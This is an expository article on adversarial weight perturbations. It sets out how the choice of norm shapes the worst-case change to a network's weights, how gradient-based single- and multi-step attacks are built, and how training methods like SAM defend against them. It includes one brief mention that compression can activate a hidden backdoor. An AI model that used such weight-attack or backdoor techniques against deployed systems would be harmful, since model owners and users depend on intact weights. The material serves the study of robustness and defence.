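# Choosing a norm to bound adversarial changes to neural network weights

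## Weight perturbations and the norms that measure them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training is the search for good values of those weights. An adversarial weight perturbation is a small change to a trained network's weights that does as much damage as possible for its size. The usual measure of size is a norm, which turns millions of individual weight changes into a single number. Several norms are in use, and they allow different changes, so a network that withstands perturbations limited by one norm can fail under perturbations limited by another.

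An image classifier takes pixel values as input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a set of examples with known answers. It is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, but an attacker can use the same gradient to raise it.

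Most research on adversarial attacks concerns changes to a single input, such as an image. A change to a weight instead affects how the network processes every input. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu and colleagues call the worst-case input change "local" and the worst-case weight change "global", because an attacker of weights has to find a single change that raises the loss over many examples together. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026), Soleymani and Daneshmand use separate constants to bound how fast the output can change with the input and with the weights. They show that normalization layers, which are commonly used to aid training, can make both constants extremely large in deep networks.

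A change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a change to the input. If that layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$, adding $D$ to the matrix shifts the layer's output by $Dx$, and so does any input change $d$ with $Wd = Dx$. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that a language model with fragile weights will also be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. They offer the argument as a heuristic, since prompts are made of discrete tokens and cannot produce every input vector.

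### The formal problem

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, flatten every weight matrix of a network and join the pieces into one long vector. Call that vector $w$, let $a$ be a change to it, and let $L$ be the loss on a fixed set of examples. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{a}\; L(w+a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget, or radius, and the set of all changes within the budget is the norm ball. The sharpness of the loss at $w$ is the largest rise in loss that any change in the ball can cause.

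*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different version, in which the change has size exactly $\varepsilon$ and may alter at most $n$ weights. Requiring exactly $\varepsilon$ instead of at most $\varepsilon$ makes little difference when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the worst change normally has size $\varepsilon$ anyway. Evans and Tanner instead fix the damage, such as a particular wrong label, and look for the smallest change that produces it. If that change is larger than $\varepsilon$, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less does that damage.

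Without the limit, the problem has a trivial answer. An attacker can set every weight to zero, so that the network gives the same output for every input. The attacker can do more damage by reversing the sign of the last layer and multiplying it by a million. Wherever the right class had the highest score, it now has the lowest, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, grows without bound as the multiplier grows. This works on any network, good or bad, so we learn nothing from it about a particular network. Sun and colleagues add their constraint to rule out such "trivial corruption".

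### Four ways to measure a change

Three of the common measures are cases of one formula, the $L_p$ norm:

$$\|a\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$, the $L_p$ norm adds up the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it gives ordinary straight-line length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates, so $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. The fourth measure, the $L_0$ count, is the number of weights that changed, regardless of the size of the change. For the vector $a=(0.03,\,-0.04,\,0,\,0.12)$, the four values are as follows.

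| Measure | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of nonzero entries | 3 |
| $L_1$ | sum of absolute values | 0.19 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squares | 0.13 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest absolute value | 0.12 |

Doubling every entry doubles the last three values, but the number of nonzero entries stays at 3. A norm must scale with its vector, so $L_0$ is not a true norm, although many papers call it the "0-norm".

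The last two values hardly differ for four entries, but they can be very far apart for a network. Suppose one attacker shifts a million weights by 0.001 each and another shifts a single weight by 1. Both changes have an $L_2$ norm of 1, so any $L_2$ budget allows both or neither. The first change has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.001 and an $L_1$ norm of 1,000, while both norms are 1 for the second. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001 therefore allows only the first change, and an $L_0$ budget of one weight allows only the second.

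With only two weights, the norm balls are shapes in the plane. The $L_2$ ball is a disc of radius $\varepsilon$. The $L_\infty$ ball is a square with sides of length $2\varepsilon$ parallel to the axes. At its corners both weights change by $\varepsilon$, which is not possible within the disc. The $L_1$ ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one weight changes by $\varepsilon$ and the other stays fixed. For the same $\varepsilon$, the diamond (area $2\varepsilon^2$) fits inside the disc (about $3.14\varepsilon^2$), which fits inside the square ($4\varepsilon^2$). The shape of the ball, especially its corners, determines what the worst perturbation looks like.

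An $L_0$ bound limits how many weights change, but not by how much. If only one of the two weights may change, the allowed set consists of the two axes, which extend to infinity. A limit on the count alone therefore does not prevent trivial destruction of the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested "super weights", individual weights that earlier work had located and on which some language models depend heavily. Setting them to zero in OLMo-1B, a small open model, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 3,663-fold. The same operation wrecked all five models for which the earlier work had supplied locations. In five others, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be a poor way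 to find them. Sun and colleagues rule out unlimited changes by combining the count with a size limit.

All four measures treat the weights as one long list. Others, such as the spectral norm, depend on how the weights are arranged in matrices.

### Random and worst-case changes

Almost all the weight changes in a norm ball with millions of dimensions have very little effect on the loss. A small change $a$ moves the loss by roughly $a\cdot g$, the sum of each weight's change times its slope, where $g$ is the gradient. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the terms in this sum nearly cancel. Sun and colleagues work this out for the $L_2$ norm. In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the worst change raises the loss by about $\varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the length of the gradient, whereas the average effect of a random change is of order $\varepsilon^2$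 times the average curvature of the loss. For a network with $k$ weights, a typical random change achieves about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the worst-case rise. With 20 million weights, that is one part in 4,500, and a few thousand more random trials would not reach the worst case.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had found the same square-root factor for perturbations to the inputs of linear classifiers. Networks usually have far more weights than inputs, so one would expect a wider gap for weights.

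Sun and colleagues measured it on ResNet-34, a standard image classifier that gets 72.5% of ImageNet images right.

| Shift applied to every weight | Accuracy, random signs | Accuracy, signs from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In each row, both columns shift every weight by the same magnitude, so the two changes are equally large under $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ and differ only in their signs. At a shift of 0.001, that difference in signs changes accuracy by fifty percentage points. In the bottom row, the allowed shift is so large that the choice of signs no longer matters, and accuracy falls to 0.1%, which is what guessing would score on ImageNet's thousand classes.

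The useful range of budgets depends on the network. In the same experiments, an LSTM, an older type of language model, lost no performance at a budget of 0.001 and very little at 0.01. The number of weights allowed to change also matters. When Sun and colleagues changed only 100 weights of ResNet-34, by up to 1 each, choosing the weights by gradient still reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while choosing them at random did no visible harm.

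Chen and colleagues report an even starker contrast in language models with seven or eight billion weights. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge did not change until the noise exceeded about 0.0015 per weight. They also moved the weights along the worst direction they could find, at matched $L_2$ length, and the model had lost every ability tested by the first distance they plotted. They call the first shape a basin and the second a cliff. Scoring each answer as right or wrong partly explains the basin's flat floor, but it less easily explains the cliff. When they scored the model by the probabilities it assigned, the basin's surface sloped smoothly.

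All such experiments only approximate the worst case, because nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network. Sun and colleagues use a single-step attack, which uses one gradient to choose a change of the full permitted size. Chen and colleagues use a multi-step attack, which follows a series of gradients and brings the change back within the permitted size after each step. Both methods give a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Sun and colleagues prove that their estimate becomes exact as the permitted size shrinks to zero, assuming the loss is smooth and convex near $w$, which may not hold for real networks.

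### Why people study the worst case

The largest increase in loss that any weight change of size $\varepsilon$ can cause is an upper bound on the increase from any accident or attack of that size. An attacker can cause catastrophic failure by flipping one well-chosen bit in a language model's weight file, according to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025). Memory faults can also silently corrupt deployed models without an attacker, according to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). Engineers change weights on purpose when they compress a model by rounding weights, deleting them or replacing a matrix with a simpler one. Evans and Tanner show that this last method can switch on a hidden backdoor in a network whose uncompressed version keeps its normal accuracy.

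The remaining reason comes from training. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that networks do better on new data when their weights are in a flat minimum, a region where the loss stays low as the weights change. In 2020 three groups developed training methods based on this idea, and research on adversarial weight perturbation largely began with that work.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu and colleagues, extends adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. With standard adversarial training, one network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. At each training step, AWP also shifts the weights in a damaging direction, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then undoes the shift.

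Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) applies the idea to ordinary training. It minimises the highest loss within a norm ball around the weights, rather than the loss at the weights themselves, and needs two gradient computations per step instead of one. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) report that SAM reduced one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

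Sun and colleagues' corruption-resistant training minimises a weighted mix of the losses at the original weights $w$ and at the perturbed weights. It raised ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 96.1%. Under an $L_2$ attack of size 0.2, the network's accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 71.4% for a normally trained network.

All three methods face a difficulty that does not arise in attacks on images. In *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai and colleagues point out that the attacker and the trainer adjust the same weights, one to raise the loss and the other to lower it. The three methods address this by making the attack temporary. They compute a gradient at the perturbed weights, then apply the resulting update to the original weights.

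These methods are still spreading, but the theory behind them looks weaker than it did. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) claims the first use of SAM in the later training stages of a large language model. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers on modular addition, a task on which networks first memorise the examples and only much later, if at all, learn the rule. SAM alone produced much flatter solutions that still only memorised the examples. When combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, it made the networks learn the rule up to four times sooner. So flatness seems to speed up generalization that something else causes, at least on such tasks. The case based on attacks, faults and compression does not depend on whether flatness causes generalization.

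### Nobody looks at the weights

The practice of bounding attacks by a norm comes from work on images, where the attacker wants a picture that fools the classifier but still looks normal to a person. The norm is meant to approximate how noticeable a change is, but $L_p$ norms do this poorly. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people strengthen a change to a picture until they could just notice it. One comparison used two changes to a photograph of a cat, each altering 288 colour values. One change was scattered at random and the other was placed around the eyes. At equal strength, the two have the same size under every $L_p$ norm. The median viewer noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37, so no $L_p$ norm can correctly measure how noticeable a change is. Yet 27 of the 32 papers that Sen and colleagues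 surveyed relied on such norms, half of those 27 because earlier papers had.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats closeness in an $L_p$ norm as neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which is almost invisible but can be a very large change in these norms. Fawzi and colleagues had already concluded that no norm is right for all images and that the choice depends on the application.

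For images, the norm is meant to reflect which changes people can see, and researchers can test this by showing people the images. Weights allow no such test, because nobody inspects a file of several billion numbers by eye, and a checksum flags a changed file whether one weight moved by 50 or all of them moved by 0.001. Staying hidden therefore gives no reason to prefer one norm to another. The choice might instead be justified by the process that changes the weights. Rounding moves nearly all of them a little, which resembles an $L_\infty$ limit, and a bit flip moves one of them by a possibly enormous amount, which resembles an $L_0$ limit. The justification could also be a proof that a limit in some norm keeps the network's output close to what it was. A training method such as SAM doesn't model a physical process, so the test of its norm is whether the resulting networks are any better.

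## How the norm determines the worst perturbation

Near the trained weights, the loss is approximately linear, so a small change $a$ raises it by about $a\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. Instead of maximising the loss directly, which is hard, an attacker can find the $a$ within the budget that maximises $a\cdot g$. This easier problem has an exact solution for every $L_p$ norm, and computing it takes only one gradient. The solution varies greatly with the norm. For the same gradient, the worst change under an $L_\infty$ budget moves every weight by the same magnitude, while the worst change under an $L_1$ budget moves only one weight.

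### The dual norm

The starting point is the Taylor expansion of the loss:

$$L(w+a)=L(w)+a\cdot g+\tfrac12\,a^{\top}Ha+\dots$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slopes change as the weights move. Halving $a$ halves the slope term $a\cdot g$ and quarters the curvature term after it. Unless the gradient is zero, the slope term therefore dominates for a small enough budget, and a first-order analysis keeps only that term.

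Hölder's inequality limits how large it can get. For any two numbers $p$ and $q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$,

$$a\cdot g\;\le\;\|a\|_p\,\|g\|_q .$$

Since $\|a\|_p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the first-order rise in loss is at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, and some change in the ball always reaches that value. The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual, and $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are dual to each other. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) gives the same result for any norm, including norms on matrices, with the dual norm of $g$ defined as the largest value of $a\cdot g$ over all changes $a$ of size 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) uses the same argument for changes to a network's input.

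For the three familiar norms one can find the worst change without Hölder's inequality.

An $L_\infty$ bound limits each weight separately, so moving one weight does not reduce how far the others can move. *Gradient $\ell_1$ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-line proof of the worst case. No entry of $a$ can exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, so weight $i$ can add at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. The total increase is therefore at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, and the attacker achieves it by moving every weight by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope, $a=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.

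Under $L_2$, the dot product $a\cdot g$ equals the length of $a$ times the length of $g$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when the angle is zero, so the worst change points along the gradient, $a=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, and the rise is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

Under $L_1$, the absolute changes to the weights can sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Each unit of change to a weight can raise the loss by the magnitude of that weight's slope, so the worst perturbation changes only the weight with the steepest slope and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

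Take a network with four weights, a gradient of $g=(3,1,1,1)$ and a budget of 0.1.

| Norm | Worst change | Rise in loss | Part due to the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 100% |
| $L_2$ | (0.087, 0.029, 0.029, 0.029) | 0.346 | 75% |
| $L_\infty$ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 50% |

If one of the slopes were negative, the attacker would lower that weight instead of raising it, and the damage would be the same.

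The differences grow with the number of weights. Suppose the network has 1,000 weights, one with slope 3 and the rest with slope 1, and the budget is 0.001. The first-order rise is 0.003 under $L_1$, 0.032 under $L_2$ and 1.002 under $L_\infty$. The steep weight now accounts for less than 1% of the rise under $L_2$ and 0.3% under $L_\infty$. Part of this spread arises because an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 allows much larger changes under $L_\infty$ than under $L_1$, so these figures don't rank the norms.

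The dual norm also indicates what a defence should reduce. Alizadeh and colleagues wanted networks to stay accurate after quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values and so moves no weight by more than half the spacing. This is an $L_\infty$ limit, whose dual norm is $L_1$, so they added the $L_1$ norm of the gradient to the training loss as a penalty. They rounded the weights and internal signals of a small image classifier to 4 bits. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5% without a penalty, 63.9% with a penalty on the gradient's $L_2$ norm and 86.0% with the $L_1$ penalty.

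### The general formula and a cap on the number of weights

For any other $p$ above 1, the worst change follows from the condition under which Hölder's inequality becomes an equality. The signs of $a$ and $g$ must agree, and $|a_i|^p$ must be proportional to $|g_i|^q$. This gives

$$a_i=\varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\;\frac{|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}}{\Big(\sum_j |g_j|^{p/(p-1)}\Big)^{1/p}} .$$

The denominator only scales the change to the permitted size, and the exponent $1/(p-1)$ determines how the change is divided among the weights. At $p=2$ the exponent is 1, and each weight moves in proportion to its slope. At $p=3$ a weight with three times the slope of another moves only 1.7 times as far. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards 0, and in the limit only the signs of the slopes matter. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates on the weight with the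 steepest slope.

Sun and colleagues also cap the number of weights that may change at $n$. For any fixed choice of $n$ weights, the largest possible rise is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of their slopes, which is greatest when those slopes are the $n$ largest in absolute value. The attacker therefore keeps the $n$ largest entries of $g$ in absolute value, sets the others to zero and applies the formula above to what remains. Finding these entries takes almost no time compared with computing the gradient over a whole dataset.

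In the four-weight example, a cap of two lowers the $L_\infty$ damage from 0.6 to 0.4 and the $L_2$ damage from 0.346 to 0.316. The $L_1$ damage stays at 0.3 because that attack already changed only one weight. With a cap of one, all three norms allow the same changes, and the damage is 0.3 under each.

### Many tiny changes or a few large ones

Sun and colleagues ran their main comparison under the $L_\infty$ norm, first with no cap on the number of weights changed and then with a cap of $n=100$. They used an image classifier on two datasets, a language model, a grammatical parser and a translation model. For the random control, they replaced the gradient in the same formula with a vector of Gaussian noise. This moves every weight by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, or only 100 randomly chosen weights when the cap applies.

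Because ImageNet is so large, Sun and colleagues computed that gradient on its validation images. They measured accuracy on the same images, which favours the attack. For the other tasks, they computed the gradient on the training data.

The uncapped attack cut ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet to 22.2% at a shift of 0.001. The table compares that result with those for the other networks and the capped attacks. The figures are percentages, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores (a standard measure of overlap with human translations, out of 100). "Same" means within 0.1 of the original.

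| Network and task | No attack | All weights, 0.001 | 100 weights, 0.1 | 100 weights, 1 | 100 weights, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.2 | 67.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 36.1 | same | same | 44.8 |
| Parser | 87.3 | 80.6 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, translation | 35.33 | 33.62 | 31.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shifting 100 randomly chosen weights by 1 did almost no harm to any of these networks. Shifting them by 10 ruined the ImageNet classifier and cut the parser's score to 31.9%, but the CIFAR-10 classifier still scored 77.1%. The language model withstood a shift of 10 even when the 100 weights were chosen using gradients.

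Whether the CIFAR-10 classifier or the parser is more robust depends on the type of budget. When every weight moves by 0.001, the classifier loses 58 points and the parser loses 7. When 100 weights move by 0.1, the classifier loses nothing and the parser becomes close to useless. The parser's small size probably explains part of this difference. Its hidden layer has only 50 units, so 100 weights make up a larger fraction of the network, and an attack on all its weights has fewer small contributions to add together.

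The ImageNet results also show that the uncapped attack does nearly all its damage through millions of weights rather than a few critical ones, with each weight contributing a tiny amount with the right sign. Moving the 100 steepest weights by 0.01 had no visible effect, yet the uncapped attack lowers accuracy by fifty points while moving those same weights only a tenth as far. A capped attack must instead make large changes to weights that have an unusually strong influence on the output.

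Those influential weights are unevenly spread. Sun and colleagues attacked 100 weights in one part of a network at a time. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, with an $L_2$ budget of 100, attacking any of the first three groups of layers reduced accuracy to between 11.8% and 13.5%, close to guessing, but attacking the last group left it at 92.5%. In the translation model's decoder, which produces the output sentence, the last layer was the most vulnerable. At one budget, attacking it reduced the score to 1.97, while attacking any other decoder layer left the score at 31 or higher.

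Sensitivity also depended on the type of layer, and normalization layers were the most sensitive. Convolution layers were more sensitive than fully connected ones, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a convolution applying the same few weights at every position in the image. Word embeddings held up well when the number of changed entries was capped, because 100 changed entries can affect only a handful of words. This protection depends on the cap, so it gives no reason to expect embeddings to withstand a small shift in every entry.

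### Why random changes are so weak

The square-root gap between random and worst-case changes under an $L_2$ budget follows from symmetry. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along the first one, only the first coordinate of $a$ affects the first-order loss. In a random change, the squares of all $k$ coordinates add up to $\varepsilon^2$ and are equal on average, so the first coordinate is typically about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ in size, compared with $\varepsilon$ in the worst-case change.

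Sun and colleagues derive the whole distribution. Let $\eta$ be the size of a random change's first-order effect as a fraction of the worst case. Its probability density is proportional to

$$(1-\eta^2)^{(k-3)/2}.$$

With three weights the exponent is zero, so every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The exponent rises to about ten million with 20 million weights, and almost all of the probability is then concentrated at fractions near zero. The chance that a random change achieves even 1% of the worst-case rise is less than one in $10^{400}$.

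*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives the average rise, which depends only on curvature, more exactly as $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2k$. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all $k$ axes.

Sun and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with an $L_2$ budget of 0.0005. The gradient-based change raised the loss by 0.044. They also tried 10,000 random changes of the same length, and 99.5% of them moved the loss by less than 0.00007. The gradient-based change therefore had over 600 times the effect of 99.5% of the random ones, though Sun and colleagues cautiously put the gap at more than 400 times. The random effects were nearly three times as large as the formula predicted, perhaps because the formula leaves out curvature.

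Random signs under an $L_\infty$ budget fail for a related reason. The contributions $\pm\varepsilon|g_i|$ mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, whereas with the right signs they add up to $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. These values are 0.346 and 0.6 in the four-weight example, where random signs do reasonably well, but 0.032 and 1.002 in the 1,000-weight example. Alizadeh and colleagues measured both gradient norms in a normally trained image classifier and found the $L_1$ norm to be orders of magnitude larger. This is consistent with the random columns in Sun and colleagues' results, where the perturbations were harmless.

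If at most 100 weights can change, a random attack almost certainly misses the weights that matter, as well as getting the signs wrong.

### When the slope is a poor guide

All of this assumes the slope term is much larger than the curvature term. Suppose the four-weight network with $g=(3,1,1,1)$ has strong curvature along its second weight, so moving that weight by $t$ adds $50t^2$ to the loss in addition to the slope term.

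With an $L_2$ budget of 0.01, following the gradient works well: the change along it raises the loss by 0.035, while using the whole budget on the second weight raises it by 0.015. With a budget of 0.1, following the gradient is a poor choice, because it raises the loss by 0.388, while changing the second weight alone raises it by 0.6. In general, if the loss has slope $G$ and curvature $c$ along some direction, the slope and curvature terms are equal at a distance of $2G/c$, and beyond that distance the curvature term is larger.

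How far the attack falls short of the true maximum depends on the norm. At a budget of 0.1 in this example, the $L_1$ attack picks the first weight and gets 0.3, half of what the second weight would have given. The $L_\infty$ attack gets 1.1, which is the true maximum, because it moves the second weight the full distance anyway. It can still miss the maximum when curvature links several weights, because the best sign for one then depends on the signs of the others.

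A cap on the number of weights similarly makes the estimate less reliable. For an $L_2$ budget, Sun and colleagues' bound on the error of the first-order attack contains a factor of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the cap. With 20 million weights and a cap of 100, that factor is about 450, though the actual error may be far smaller than the bound. The factor arises because the 100 steepest weights hold only part of the gradient, and the curvature along them is not guaranteed to be low.

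At an exact minimum, the gradient is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change in loss in any direction and cannot identify the worst perturbation. That perturbation then depends on the curvature term, and the norm determines how hard it is to find. The answers below assume that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction.

- Under $L_2$, the worst change lies along the direction of greatest curvature, and the rise is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$.
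- Under $L_1$, the worst change moves the single weight with the greatest curvature of its own.
- Under $L_\infty$, the worst change is at one of the corners of the ball. With $k$ weights there are $2^k$ corners, and Alizadeh and colleagues point out that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) applies this to measurements of sharpness. Worst-case sharpness at a small $L_2$ radius measures the largest eigenvalue of $H$ when the weights are at a minimum, and the length of the gradient when they are not. Average-case sharpness depends on the trace of $H$ in both situations. Two networks can therefore have the same worst-case sharpness for different reasons if only one has finished training.

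Training in practice rarely reaches an exact minimum. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, the slope term dominates for most of training, and curvature becomes comparable only late in training, when gradients are small. Their method fixes the rise in loss at $\sigma$, rather than fixing the radius, and uses the first-order formula to compute the $L_2$ radius that should produce it, $\sigma/\|g\|_2$. This radius grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so their algorithm has to cap it.

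Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around a partly trained ResNet-18 and compared two directions from the current weights, both scaled to the same length. One was the local gradient, and the other was the gradient at the point reached after one step uphill. The second direction led to higher loss at larger distances. They prove that this must happen beyond some distance when the loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic and the two gradients are not parallel. The step uphill changes the gradient by an amount proportional to $H$ times the original gradient, and multiplying by $H$ magnifies the components with high curvature. The second gradient therefore leans towards the directions in which the loss rises most at large distances.

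Alizadeh and colleagues tested the first-order prediction at a realistic budget. They added noise as large as the errors from 4-bit rounding to a ResNet-18 and compared the actual loss on CIFAR-10 with the predicted loss. The two correlated strongly but did not match exactly. Controlling the slope was also not always enough to preserve accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with the $L_1$ gradient penalty fell from 70.1% to 0.2% accuracy after rounding to 4 bits, no better than a network trained without the penalty. A stronger penalty raised accuracy after rounding to 55.3% but lowered accuracy before rounding to 64.0%.

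### Taking several steps

An attacker can allow for curvature without computing $H$ by taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Zhang and colleagues start from $a=0$. At each step they compute the gradient at the perturbed weights $w+a$ on one batch of data, then add the best change of size $\alpha$ for the chosen norm. This change is a multiple of the gradient for $L_2$ and a multiple of the gradient's signs for $L_\infty$. If the total change then exceeds the budget, they replace it with the nearest permitted change, which is called projection.

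"Nearest" here means nearest in $L_2$ distance, whatever norm defines the budget, because under $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ distance there may be several nearest points. Suppose the change after some steps is $(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$ and the budget is 0.1.

| Budget | Projection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | shrink the whole vector to length $\varepsilon$ | (0.087, 0.029, 0.029, 0.029) |
| $L_\infty$ | clip each entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ | (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) |
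| $L_1$ | reduce every entry's size by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |

Rescaling preserves the direction of the change. Clipping reduces only the entries that are too large, so further steps can keep raising the others until they also reach the limit. The $L_1$ rule sets small entries to zero. Each rule pushes the attack towards the shape that the first-order solution already had under that norm. Zhang and colleagues use only rescaling and clipping, and note that projection is difficult for a general $p$. When they cap the number of weights that can change, they keep the $n$ largest entries and then rescale or clip them.

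To reach the edge of the ball, $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ must satisfy $K\alpha\ge\varepsilon$. In their training method, Zhang and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to $1.5\varepsilon/K$, and their attacks usually run through the training data once. Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically. They find that as few as 20 steps are typically enough for the estimate to settle.

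Zhang and colleagues tested normally trained networks with both kinds of attack. The table shows cases where the budgets match. The image classifier is a ResNet-101, and the detection score is mean average precision, in per cent.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.1 | 94.5 | 82.8 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.00005 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 62.6 |
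| Object detection | $L_2$, 0.2 | 74.9 | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Object detection | $L_\infty$, 0.00005 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| English–Vietnamese translation | $L_\infty$, 0.0005 | 30.64 | 30.03 | 6.66 |
| German–English translation | $L_2$, 0.2 | 35.32 | 34.61 | 32.66 |

The English–Vietnamese model would have seemed robust at that budget if tested only with the single-step attack. The multi-step attack usually causes more damage, but in the fourth row the single-step attack was slightly stronger, perhaps because each of the smaller steps relied on a noisy gradient from a small batch. Both attacks give only lower bounds on the worst-case damage, so the larger of the two is the sensible estimate.

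The gap looks widest under a cap of 100 weights. In Sun and colleagues' single-step test, moving 100 weights of a German–English translation model by up to 0.1 lowered its score from 35.33 to 31.68. Zhang and colleagues attacked a model of the same design with several steps and a limit of 0.005, one-twentieth as large, and its score fell from 35.32 to 18.30. Curvature that the first gradient misses could account for some of the difference. But in the attack as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a sign step moves every weight by the same distance, so after the first step all the changes tie for largest and the rule for keeping 100 of them does not determine which to keep. The size of the gap will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test with a clear rule for choosing the weights.

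## Comparing budgets under different norms

A budget of 0.1 allows much larger changes under the $L_\infty$ norm than under the $L_2$ norm. In a network with 42.5 million weights, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows a change whose $L_2$ length is about 650. Zhang and colleagues attacked a network of that size with $L_2$ budgets between 0.02 and 0.5 and $L_\infty$ budgets between 0.00001 and 0.0002. Judging which of those attacks was harsher for its budget requires a rule for when an $L_2$ budget and an $L_\infty$ budget count as equal. Several rules are reasonable, and for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.00005 they give $L_2$ budgets from 0.00005 to 0.33.

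### How far apart the norms can be

For any change $a$ to $k$ weights,

$$\|a\|_\infty\;\le\;\|a\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{k}\,\|a\|_\infty .$$

The sum of the squared changes is at least the largest square and at most $k$ times the largest square, so taking square roots gives both inequalities. The left one is an equality when only one weight changes, and the right one when every weight changes by the same magnitude. A single-step $L_\infty$ attack moves every weight by the full $\varepsilon$, so the change has an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ is about 6,500 for 42.5 million weights and about 84,000 for a language model with seven billion. A fixed $L_\infty$ budget therefore allows changes with a larger $L_2$ norm in larger networks.

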